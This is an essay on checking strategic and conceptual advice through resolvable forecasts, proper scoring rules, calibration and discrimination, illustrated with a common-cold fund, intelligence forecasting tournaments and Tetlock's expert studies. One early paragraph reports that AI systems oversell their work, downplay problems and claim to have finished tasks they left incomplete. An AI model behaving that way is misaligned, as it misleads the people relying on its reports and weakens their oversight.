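# Making strategic and conceptual advice checkable through forecasts and track records

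## What makes advice hard to check, and how forecasts help

Strategic advice is about what to do, such as which project to fund, market to enter or treaty to seek. Conceptual advice is about how to think, such as whether a research agenda rests on a sound idea. Consultants, scholars and intelligence analysts give both, and so do AI systems now. The people who receive advice usually cannot tell at the time whether it is good. One remedy is to have advisers state probabilities for future events, then score those forecasts against what happens. Weather forecasters developed this method first, and psychologists later applied it to politics.

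How much that helps depends on when, if ever, an answer arrives. Some advice can be checked at once, at least in part. Intercept's *Ending respiratory infections* introduces a $500 million philanthropic fund against colds, flu and similar illnesses, and argues that preventive drugs and air cleaning could together eliminate most of the viruses, though neither could alone. The argument rests on a short calculation. If 62% of people take a drug that prevents 75% of infections, and air cleaning removes 75% of infectious particles in half of the indoor spaces that matter, transmission falls to (1 − 0.75 × 0.62) × (1 − 0.75 × 0.50) = 0.334 of its old level. A virus that used to pass from each patient to just under three others would then pass to fewer than one, and die out. Readers can check this arithmetic immediately, though not the assumptions behind it.

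Other advice can be checked only later. For example, Intercept plans to have mid-stage ("phase 2") trial data on its first drug candidates in three to four years, so by about 2030 anyone will be able to check whether it met that goal.

Some advice may never be tested. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI in AI safety research, describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear success criteria and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. One of its examples is steering a body of research, which includes judging whether a direction is worth pursuing. A funder who drops a direction on an adviser's recommendation won't see what it would have produced.

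The difficulty is old, but reliance on AI makes it more pressing. Capgemini (2026), a consultancy, surveyed 500 top executives and found that more than half already used AI, actively or selectively, to support strategic decisions. Most of that use is still research and summarising, though the same executives expect AI to challenge their strategic thinking within three years. Meanwhile Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from an AI safety group, complains that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. These faults turn up mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. Strategy is both. (Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, has gone further and asked what it would take to defer to AI on the strategy of AI safety itself.)

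### Three methods

One method is to draw resolvable predictions from the advice, which are statements about the future precise enough that anyone can later tell whether they came true. Each prediction needs resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for judging it true or false. This method tests the advice itself, or at least the parts that concern observable events.

Another way to check advice is to score the adviser over time. The resulting track record has to include the misses and, as far as possible, some account of the questions the adviser chose to skip. It tests the adviser directly, but it supports today's recommendation only to the extent that today's question resembles the old ones.

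The last is to test the adviser on past cases, which forecasters call pastcasting. An examiner might give the adviser what people knew about cold vaccines in 2015 and ask which candidates would reach human trials by 2025. The examiner can score the answers that afternoon instead of waiting ten years. The danger is leakage, which happens when the adviser has information about the outcome that it shouldn't have. For example, an AI system trained on news from 2025 may remember the outcome rather than predict it.

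### Should a donor pay to end the common cold?

A donor deciding whether to give to Intercept would want to know if it will succeed, but that question is too vague to forecast. In 2026 the writer of the blog Astral Codex Ten instead asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. These forecasters are language models inside a program that makes them search for, read and weigh evidence before they state a probability. FutureSearch's system gave 7%, after five minutes, 212 sources and $8 in fees. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, one of a small group of people selected for unusually accurate past forecasts, gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording.

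FutureSearch's system gave four reasons. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of work on vaccines has failed. Intercept's timetable leaves little time for late-stage trials, approval and mass use before 2040. People may not bother to use a nasal spray regularly to prevent a mild illness. And the United States doesn't routinely count colds across its population, so it might be impossible to show that colds had halved even if they had.

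The three answers are very close, but that is weak evidence that they are accurate, since forecasters who read the same web pages can make the same mistake. The outcome in 2040 will also do little to show which forecast was best. If colds do not halve, 7% will have beaten 8.8% by less than 0.003 on the scoring scale explained below. It is also unclear how much a good record on other questions should count here. AI systems have probably matched superforecasters on one standard benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, but there is less data on how they handle long-range and unusual questions. The blogger raised a similar doubt about the same two systems' forecasts for a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. The systems gave it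 a 1% and a 2.2% chance. The blogger, whose own movement was spending heavily on that treaty, set the numbers aside on the grounds that such systems are not good at questions of this kind.

So the donor wants predictions that resolve sooner. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, gives a useful standard for writing them, called the "clairvoyance test". A question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the words mean. The question about colds fails because "the rate of colds" could mean the number of illnesses or the number of people who fall ill at least once in a year. Tetlock and colleagues also want questions of middling difficulty, because obvious or impossible questions don't reveal skill. The five predictions below aim to meet both standards, and their dates and thresholds are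 illustrative.

1. Trial start: by 30 June 2027, researchers will give the vaccine APL-10456 to a first patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The vaccine targets rhinoviruses, which cause most colds. Xinhua's *Early trial of "common cold" vaccine candidate shows encouraging signs* (2026) reports that a single dose raised immune responses against all three rhinovirus species in healthy volunteers, and that a COPD study should begin in the first half of 2027.

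2. Trial result: by the end of 2027, the nasal powder INNA-051 will beat a placebo on whatever measure its phase 2 trial registered as primary. The powder primes the nose's own defences and is not aimed at any single virus. The trial may enrol as many as 1,100 people, according to OINDP News' *ENA Respiratory initiates Phase 2 trial of INNA-051 intranasal dry powder TLR2/6 agonist* (2026). RT Magazine reports that the first part is complete and that a larger second part will run in the next respiratory virus season.

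3. Approval: by the end of 2034, the US regulator will approve a product that prevents rhinovirus infection. None exists so far, and Intercept expects its more ambitious candidates to need longer than five to seven years to reach the market.

4. Cost: by the end of 2031, a drug company will agree to pay for the final-stage trial of a product that Intercept backed. FutureSearch's system judged $500 million far too little for the whole job. Intercept's reply, in effect, is that it need only carry two or more products through phase 2, after which industry will take over the bill. This prediction turns on exactly that disagreement.

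5. Adoption: in the third year after approval, at least 30% of American adults will take the product. Intercept hopes for about 60% and calls that a realistic ceiling. Put 30% into its formula in place of 62%, and the two technologies together eliminate only viruses that pass to fewer than about 2.1 people, instead of 3.

Forecasting each step separately also reveals disagreements that a single number hides. If five requirements must all hold, and each has a 60% chance once the earlier ones are met, the chance that all five hold is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. One adviser can say 8% about 2040 while thinking each step is likelier than not to succeed, and another can reach the same 8% by being sure of the science and pessimistic about adoption. The donor would learn which of them to believe years before 2040. Five linked predictions are still a weaker test than five independent ones, because without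 an approval, for example, there is no adoption to measure.

Even if all five forecasts resolve and the adviser did well on them, much of the donor's question is still open. Part of it is a value judgement. Intercept observes that global health funders tend to favour diseases that kill large numbers of people, whereas colds cause an enormous total burden but fewer deaths. No trial result can settle how to weigh a great many miserable weeks against a death. The donor also has to compare different uses of the money, but will only ever see what one of them achieved.

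The 7% forecast is the chance that colds halve, and it doesn't measure how much Intercept changes that chance. I think that effect matters if a donor's money is at stake.

Imperial College London and the company Apollo Therapeutics have worked on rhinovirus vaccines since 2017, and if theirs succeeds, Intercept may deserve little of the credit. How much the fund raises the chance of success matters more than the 7% itself. Intercept estimates that these infections cost roughly $600 billion a year worldwide in lost productivity. Halving that loss for a single year would be worth $300 billion, so the fund would repay its $500 million by raising the chance of success by about 0.17 percentage points, leaving aside the cost of making and delivering the products. A donor who accepts those figures could reasonably give at 7%, but could also reasonably refuse at 50% if the halving would happen without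 the fund. Forecasts conditional on a decision are meant to estimate this difference, though they have difficulties of their own.

### Turning predictions into a score

A 70% forecast is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so counting hits is not a good way to score it. Meteorologists faced this problem early, and Brier (1950) addressed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters there could either ignore the official scoring system or announce whatever would score well. Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to announce anything other than what they thought.

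The Brier score, in the form now usual for yes-or-no questions, is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst, and a forecaster who says 50% to everything gets 0.25. Brier's original version also counted the squared gap for the event not happening, which doubles every score. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. Here are both scores for an adviser who has answered five unrelated questions.

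| Stated probability | Did it happen? | Squared gap | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | yes | 0.04 | −0.223 |
| 0.6 | no | 0.36 | −0.916 |
| 0.1 | no | 0.01 | −0.105 |
| 0.7 | yes | 0.09 | −0.357 |
| 0.3 | yes | 0.49 | −1.204 |
| Average | | 0.198 | −0.561 |

The last question alone accounts for half of the Brier total. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen receives a Brier penalty of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a logarithmic score of −4.6. At 100%, the logarithmic score is minus infinity. Under logarithmic scoring, one such error can dominate a short record, and accelxr points out in *Automated Oracle* that a cautious forecaster with few questions may therefore move towards 50%. The Brier score has the opposite weakness of giving little credit for getting small risks exactly right.

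Both scores are proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if, by her own lights, a forecaster can expect no better score than the one she gets by stating her true belief, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let her believe that the chance is q and state p. The penalty she expects is

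q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q. If she believes 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she reports that honestly and 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100%. Her expected logarithmic score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which has a single peak, also at p = q.

It is easy to pick a scoring rule that rewards exaggeration. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, warns against using the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects to lose 0.42 by saying 70% but only 0.30 by saying 100%.

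### Calibration and discrimination

A proper score makes honesty pay, but an honest adviser may still know nothing. To see what an adviser knows, one can split the Brier score into parts. Group the forecasts by stated probability, and compare each group with how often its events happened. Then

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability stated in a group and the frequency observed there. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, or base rate, b. (Both averages weight a group by its size, and meteorologists call the two terms "reliability" and "resolution".) Uncertainty is b(1 − b). It depends only on the questions, and it peaks when half of the events happen. Kolassa works through a set of 64 forecasts:

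| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 3 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.875 |

The calibration error is 0.012, discrimination is 0.061 and uncertainty is 0.249, which gives a Brier score of 0.199. The forecaster's worst error is saying "never" about things that happen a quarter of the time. An easy correction is to replace each stated probability with the observed frequency, which lowers the score to about 0.188. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the formula from this comparison. The calibration term is how much the correction improves the score, and the discrimination term is how much better the corrected forecasts score than always forecasting the base rate.

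The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can always make stated probabilities match how often events happen, but it cannot improve a forecaster's discrimination, which is the ability to tell one case from another.

The extreme case is an adviser who always states the base rate. In the five-question example, three of the five events happened, so this adviser says 60% every time. The calibration is perfect, the discrimination is zero, and the score is 0.24, which equals the uncertainty term. Similarly, if one drug candidate in ten wins approval and the donor's adviser gives each a 10% chance, the forecasts will look very well calibrated over the years but will never have helped the donor choose between two candidates. Brier made the same point about rain forecasts, noting that a good match between forecast and frequency does not show how useful the forecasts are,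 and that the most useful ones are generally close to 0% or 100%.

The base rate also provides the benchmark needed to interpret a score. The five-question adviser's 0.198 is better than the 0.24 that anyone who knew the base rate could have scored, but on easier questions 0.198 could be a poor result. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same set of questions.

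Five forecasts are too few to separate calibration from discrimination, which requires many forecasts at each probability level. Here each forecast is alone in its group, so the observed frequency in each group is either 0 or 1, and the formula gives the adviser the highest possible discrimination score, whatever probabilities the adviser stated. A donor who draws five predictions from one piece of advice can find out whether that advice is holding up, but learns little about the adviser's forecasting skill.

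## Intelligence estimates and the forecasting tournaments of 2011 to 2015

Intelligence analysts make far more forecasts than most advisers. They tell governments what other countries are likely to do. A single office can produce thousands of these judgements in a few years, enough to measure calibration and discrimination separately. For a long time nobody could score the judgements, because analysts expressed likelihood in words that had no agreed meaning.

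### Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates advised the US government that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed the wording with him the same question. One had meant odds of 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest something in between.

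No attack came. The Brier penalty is 0.04 for the colleague who meant 20% and 0.64 for the one who meant 80%, though both had approved the same sentence. If the attack had come, the penalties would have been reversed. The sentence itself can't be scored because it doesn't state a probability, and it would have looked reasonable whether or not the attack came.

Kent and an ally on the board, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary by attaching odds to eleven phrases. They decided that neither the evidence nor the language could support such fine distinctions, so they started again from the numbers and defined five grades of probability.

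| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and allowed no modifiers, which ruled out "serious possibility".

Some colleagues liked the scale and others laughed at it. The most determined opponents, whom Kent calls the "poets", thought it gave language a bogus precision. He grants them one good argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning of "probable" however carefully the writer chose it. He gave up on an official vocabulary and settled for persuading people one at a time.

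Kent also describes pressure from policymakers, who wouldn't accept that something was impossible to estimate and threatened to ask someone less qualified. Analysts responded with strings of "ifs" and left the reader to work out how likely each one was. The resulting forecasts were honest but very hard to mark wrong.

### Fifteen Canadian analysts

From March 2005 to December 2011, fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat put a probability beside each forecast in the internal versions of their reports. For example, "very unlikely" might be given a 1 out of 10 and "almost certain" a 9. Managers reviewed the numbers, which didn't appear in the finished reports. Because the analysts had recorded these probabilities, Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, could score the forecasts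 without guessing what the wording meant. Two outside experts judged the outcomes, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both judged.

Much of what the analysts wrote could not be scored even so.

| Judgements | Number |
|---|---|
| All judgements in the reports | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Unconditional forecasts with a number attached | 1,943 |
| Those with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
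| Those in the final analysis | 1,514 |

About 980 of the judgements explained past or current events, and about 580 were conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". Another 372 used words such as "could" or "might", which the office considered too vague to express as a number. The outcome was ambiguous in 381 cases, usually because the forecast was not precise enough. The study excluded the last 48 because a team had written them or some data were missing. Its results therefore cover 39% of the advice.

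The forecasts in that 39% were very accurate. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. Calibration error was 0.016, discrimination was 0.182, and uncertainty, the base-rate benchmark, was 0.240. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. Mandel and Barnes also added some of the missing forecasts back. Giving partial marks to the ambiguous outcomes worsened the Brier score to 0.090, and counting each "could" and "might" as 50% produced 0.097.

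The analysts' calibration error came mainly from underconfidence, which was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes moved each probability further from 50%, so that 75% became 90% and 25% became 10%. This cut the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But they tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to fit it, and they warn other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own records. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that agencies may be making underconfidence worse by training analysts to beware of overconfidence without checking whether they are in fact overconfident.

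In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) suspected that the questions were simply easy. Some 59% of the forecasts looked less than six months ahead, and 96% less than a year. Over half earned a penalty of 0 or 0.01, meaning the analysts had been almost certain and right. Experts classed 55% of the questions as "harder", but they did so after the event, and Tetlock and Mellers ask what those questions were being compared with.

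The wording of the forecasts adds to this doubt. The reports contained both "X will happen" and "X will not happen", and the study counted either as an event if it came true. Suppose nothing changes on a hundred questions, and half of the forecasts are worded each way. An analyst who gives 10% to every change and 90% to every "no change" would score 0.01 against a base-rate benchmark of 0.25, with the highest possible discrimination, but would have shown only that he expects things to stay as they are. I don't know how far this describes the Canadian forecasts, but it makes the benchmark of 0.240 easier to beat than it looks.

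Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, studied a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, of which they could code 2,013. They again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. The headline judgements, which policymakers were most likely to read, did as well as the rest, which suggested to Mandel and Barnes that easy topics were not the main explanation. The results do not show how well anyone else would have done on the same questions.

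### The tournament and its winner

Everyone in a forecasting tournament faces the same questions, so their results can be compared. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a tournament with five university-based teams. Each team could recruit, train and question forecasters and combine their answers as it liked. The intelligence community chose the questions, which ranged from the price of oil to clashes between China and Japan. A typical one asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Over the first two years 199 questions closed, after being open for 102 days on average. Forecasters could revise their answers at any time, and their scores were averaged over every day a question was open, so being right earlier improved a forecaster's score.

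The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania, won the tournament. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best methods beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by 60% and the other teams by 40%. IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

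The project also ran experiments in which it randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes three of the methods the project tested.

The first was training, a module of about 45 minutes that taught people to start from base rates, average several estimates when available, and watch for errors such as overconfidence. The second was teamwork, in which groups of up to 25 people (15 in the second year) shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. The third was to put the 60 best forecasters of the first year, about the top 2%, in five teams of their own. The project named them superforecasters.

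The table gives Brier scores from the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month. The paper uses Brier's original scale, which is twice as large, so the figures here are half the published ones.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
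| In teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone did little better than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. The superforecasters did about as well in their first week as those people did in their last. Training helped people who worked alone but made little difference inside teams, at least in that year. (Some of the "untrained" had taken a different course the year before, which would shrink the gap.)

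Effort explains part of the superforecasters' lead. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams and 1.4 for people working alone. The scoring method favors people who notice news first, a skill that policymakers might also value but that differs from predicting events further in advance.

The project's fourth method was statistical. Its algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then "extremised" the result by pushing it away from 50%. A common way to do this, and the one that Mandel and Barnes used on the Canadian numbers, turns a probability f into

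t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ),

where a is larger than 1. With a = 2.2, the value that suited the Canadian forecasts, 70% becomes 87%. The justification is that people who each say 70% may have different reasons, and someone who knew all of those reasons would be more confident than any of them. If everyone has read the same article, the argument fails and extremising only adds overconfidence.

Tetlock and colleagues estimated the gain from training at about 10%, and the gain from teams or prediction markets at about the same. The statistical methods added 35% over a plain average. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly 10% of the project's advantage over its rivals. These figures have different baselines and can't be added together, but the largest gain came from the statistical methods, which the project applied after people had made their forecasts.

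### Did skill last?

With thousands of entrants, some will do well by luck. If only luck mattered, about 2% of the first year's top 2% would have made the top 2% again. About 70% did, and the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), which takes the figures from Tetlock's book on the project.

Mellers and colleagues found that the superforecasters as a group did not regress to the mean in the second year. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* mentions some regression. Both can be right, because the superforecasters spent their second year in elite teams with a flattering title, which may have raised the group's scores enough to hide a fall in individual luck. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this problem and wanted to test how such people would do without the label. The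 evidence for lasting skill is therefore strong, but it is uncertain how much of the superforecasters' advantage was lasting.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, not just the elite forecasters, and also found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time. The better forecasters scored higher on tests of reasoning, political knowledge and open-mindedness, spent longer on each question, and updated their forecasts more often.

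Skill also seems to have carried over between subjects. In the second year, superforecasters answered an average of 95 of the 114 questions that closed. The questions ranged from crude oil to the leadership of Zimbabwe, so nobody could answer that many by keeping to a speciality. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions and a wide array of topics. But the questions all had a similar form and, as *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) notes, looked only a few weeks to several months ahead. A donor or minister can reasonably expect someone who forecast well on Russia last year to do well this year on questions about Zimbabwe that resolve within a few months. The tournament gives much less reason to trust the same person on the next decade, or on whether a theory is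 sound.

### Superforecasters against analysts with secrets

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts "who could read intercepts and other secret data". Many others repeated the claim, including Slate Star Codex. If true, it would be strong evidence that a track record can matter more than inside information.

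The usual source for it is a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues. They compared the project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on the government's classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price can serve as a probability. On 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market.

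Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at the company that grew out of the project, have since corrected the popular account of the results. They say the winning method pooled ordinary forecasters with superforecasters, and that they have no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst. Fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so he may have been relying on something else.

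A more serious problem is that the two sides combined their forecasts differently. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by a research consultancy, points out that the study compared a weighted and extremised poll of the project's forecasters with a thinly traded market of analysts. The project also ran a market, which did about as well as the analysts' market. The plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse. technicalities and colleagues think the method of combining forecasts probably explains part of the 34.7% gap, and that the analysts would probably have closed much of it if their forecasts had been combined in the same way. Nobody has run that comparison. One critic replied that pay, or a tendency among analysts to overrate secret information, could also explain the difference.

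I think the review makes the stronger argument. The like-for-like result is still interesting, because amateurs with a web browser matched people who had security clearances. But those people may not have been experts on the questions they were forecasting, since an analyst who covers the Horn of Africa may have been trading on a question about the price of the rouble.

Comparing the classified market with the agencies' written reports is even harder. Most reports contain no numbers, so Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, had people read the reports and estimate the probabilities the text implied. Mandel objected, in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, that these estimates tracked the readers' personal forecasts very closely, so the study may have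 measured the readers' accuracy rather than the reports'. The readers' own forecasts, made after reading the reports, were slightly more accurate than the market's. Kent faced the same problem some sixty years earlier, and the Canadian office avoided it by asking the analysts for a number at the time.

### Why the agencies didn't take it up

The classified prediction market opened in 2010 and collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it. The National Intelligence Council ran it for a while and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a mature system was not their job. Its funding ran out in 2020.

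Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew these projects and sorted the obstacles they described. Fifteen cited bureaucratic politics, fourteen a lack of interest among decision-makers and twelve a lack of awareness that the forecasts were accurate. Only two thought the tools were too hard to use, and two blamed a lack of transparency. The sample is small and leans towards people with links to forecasting research, so the order of the top three means little, but all three were cited far more often than the other two.

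Bureaucratic resistance comes partly from the question of who owns the tool and partly from fear. A prediction market gives a junior analyst's view the same standing as a senior one's, and a score creates a lasting record of mistakes. Some mistakes also draw far more blame than others, which the Brier score ignores. Tetlock and Mellers observe that an analyst whose only error was missing World War III should not expect public acclaim. Analysts who are judged this way have good reason to avoid being measured in any other. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman found many people in the agencies resistant to measuring accuracy and more comfortable with having colleagues review the reasoning.

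The Canadian results suggest that some of this fear is misplaced, since those analysts had a good record and reason to be bolder. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees would require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others worried that a rule would lead to box-ticking, and several said the main thing missing was a senior official who wanted to see the numbers. The British government has gone further with its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, where officials forecast geopolitical events anonymously, as Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes. Anonymity removes most of the personal risk, but it also prevents ministers from using the scores to decide which adviser to listen to.

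### Are the questions too narrow?

In an interview with Samotin and colleagues, one official complained that forecasting tools were meant to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Another said that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%.

The second complaint is too strong. Suppose evacuating an embassy would do a third as much harm as it would prevent if an attack came. The evacuation is worth ordering when the chance of an attack is above 33%, so changing the estimate from 20% to 40% would change the decision. Many decisions are less finely balanced, but nobody can know which ones without estimating the odds.

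The first complaint has more merit. One tournament question, opened in September 2011, asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the base rate, and gradually lowered their estimates. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams did worse on it than untrained people working alone. A policymaker who cared about this question presumably wanted to know whether rival navies might start a war, and the stabbing was little evidence either way.

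Conversely, if the year had ended without a death, the forecasters who said 5% would have scored well even if two warships had come within minutes of firing. Tetlock and Mellers admit that those who gave higher odds might then be right to say it almost happened, though forecasters can use the same excuse for any miss.

The Canadian study is a better test because its forecasts came from reports written for policymakers and were not chosen for being easy to score. Sixty per cent of the judgements were plain forecasts, and the researchers could score about two-thirds of those. Loose wording was the only obstacle to scoring some of the rest, and Kent's rules would have fixed it. So a good deal of real strategic advice is checkable, and more would be if analysts wrote with scoring in mind.

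The other 40% is harder to make checkable. It consists of explanations of why something happened and conditional forecasts, and policymakers often need these to choose what to do. Knowing that a government will probably fall is less useful than knowing what is weakening it, or whether sanctions would hasten its fall. The IARPA tournament included some conditional questions, but a judge can score a conditional forecast only if its condition occurs. A leader who acts on a warning may also prevent the event, which makes the forecaster look wrong.

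Policymakers also want reasons, and a pooled probability comes without any. One interviewee said that readers of intelligence struggled to interpret a number when they couldn't see the logic behind it. To address this, IARPA later funded CREATE, a programme that looked for ways to help groups write better-reasoned reports, as *Individuals vs. BARD* explains. Such reports are easier to use, but someone has to judge the reasoning, and outcomes no longer show who did best.

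A minister planning a defence budget or an alliance has to think about the next decade, but only 4% of the Canadian forecasts were for a year or more ahead. In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, the results were worst on long-range forecasts, often of five years or more.

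## Expert forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 and scored in 2022

Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the mid-1980s, about 25 years before the Good Judgment Project. Most of his questions looked one to five years ahead, but a few looked ten or 25. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and he and three colleagues then scored them. Very few expert forecasts that look so far ahead have the clear wording and numbers needed to make them worth scoring.

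### Twenty years of expert judgement

Tetlock and colleagues count 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions in the main study, which Tetlock published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to Collins's summary, *Expert Political judgment*, most had a doctorate, and they averaged twelve years of experience.

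Each expert made forecasts for four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. A typical question set out three possible futures, such as a ruling party losing its majority, keeping it or strengthening it, and the expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with those of simple rules. One, the "dart-throwing chimpanzee", gave every option the same chance. Another predicted that whatever had been happening recently would continue.

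The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than the "more of the same" rule, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report in Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011). Formal statistical models beat everyone. The experts were also overconfident. Events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

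Knowing the field helped surprisingly little. The scores below come from Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a grantmaker's review of the evidence.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Own field, 1–2 years ahead | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Own field, usually 3–5 years ahead | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Outside own field, 1–2 years ahead | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Outside own field, usually 3–5 years ahead | 0.020 | 0.021 |

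A calibration error of 0.023 means stated probabilities were typically about 15 percentage points away from the observed frequencies. A discrimination score of 0.027 means the forecasts captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes. At the longer horizon, that share fell to about 13% for experts in their own field, and outsiders did just as well. Gardner and Tetlock conclude that political knowledge stops improving forecasts beyond roughly the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper.

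Tetlock has described the decline more starkly, writing with Gardner in *Superforecasting* that accuracy approached chance three to five years out. Such statements led Open Philanthropy's reviewer to expect a bigger drop than the scores show. The small drop is consistent with Tetlock and Gardner's description, because the experts had so little accuracy to lose. Subtracting discrimination from calibration error, as the Brier formula does, gives experts in their own field −0.004 at short range and +0.005 at long range. Lower is better, and an equal-odds forecast would get roughly zero.

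How quickly accuracy declines also depends on who is forecasting. In the later Good Judgment Project, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance a year before a question closed. Superforecasters were well above chance at that point, and about as accurate as they were eight months later.

### What the chimpanzee joke leaves out

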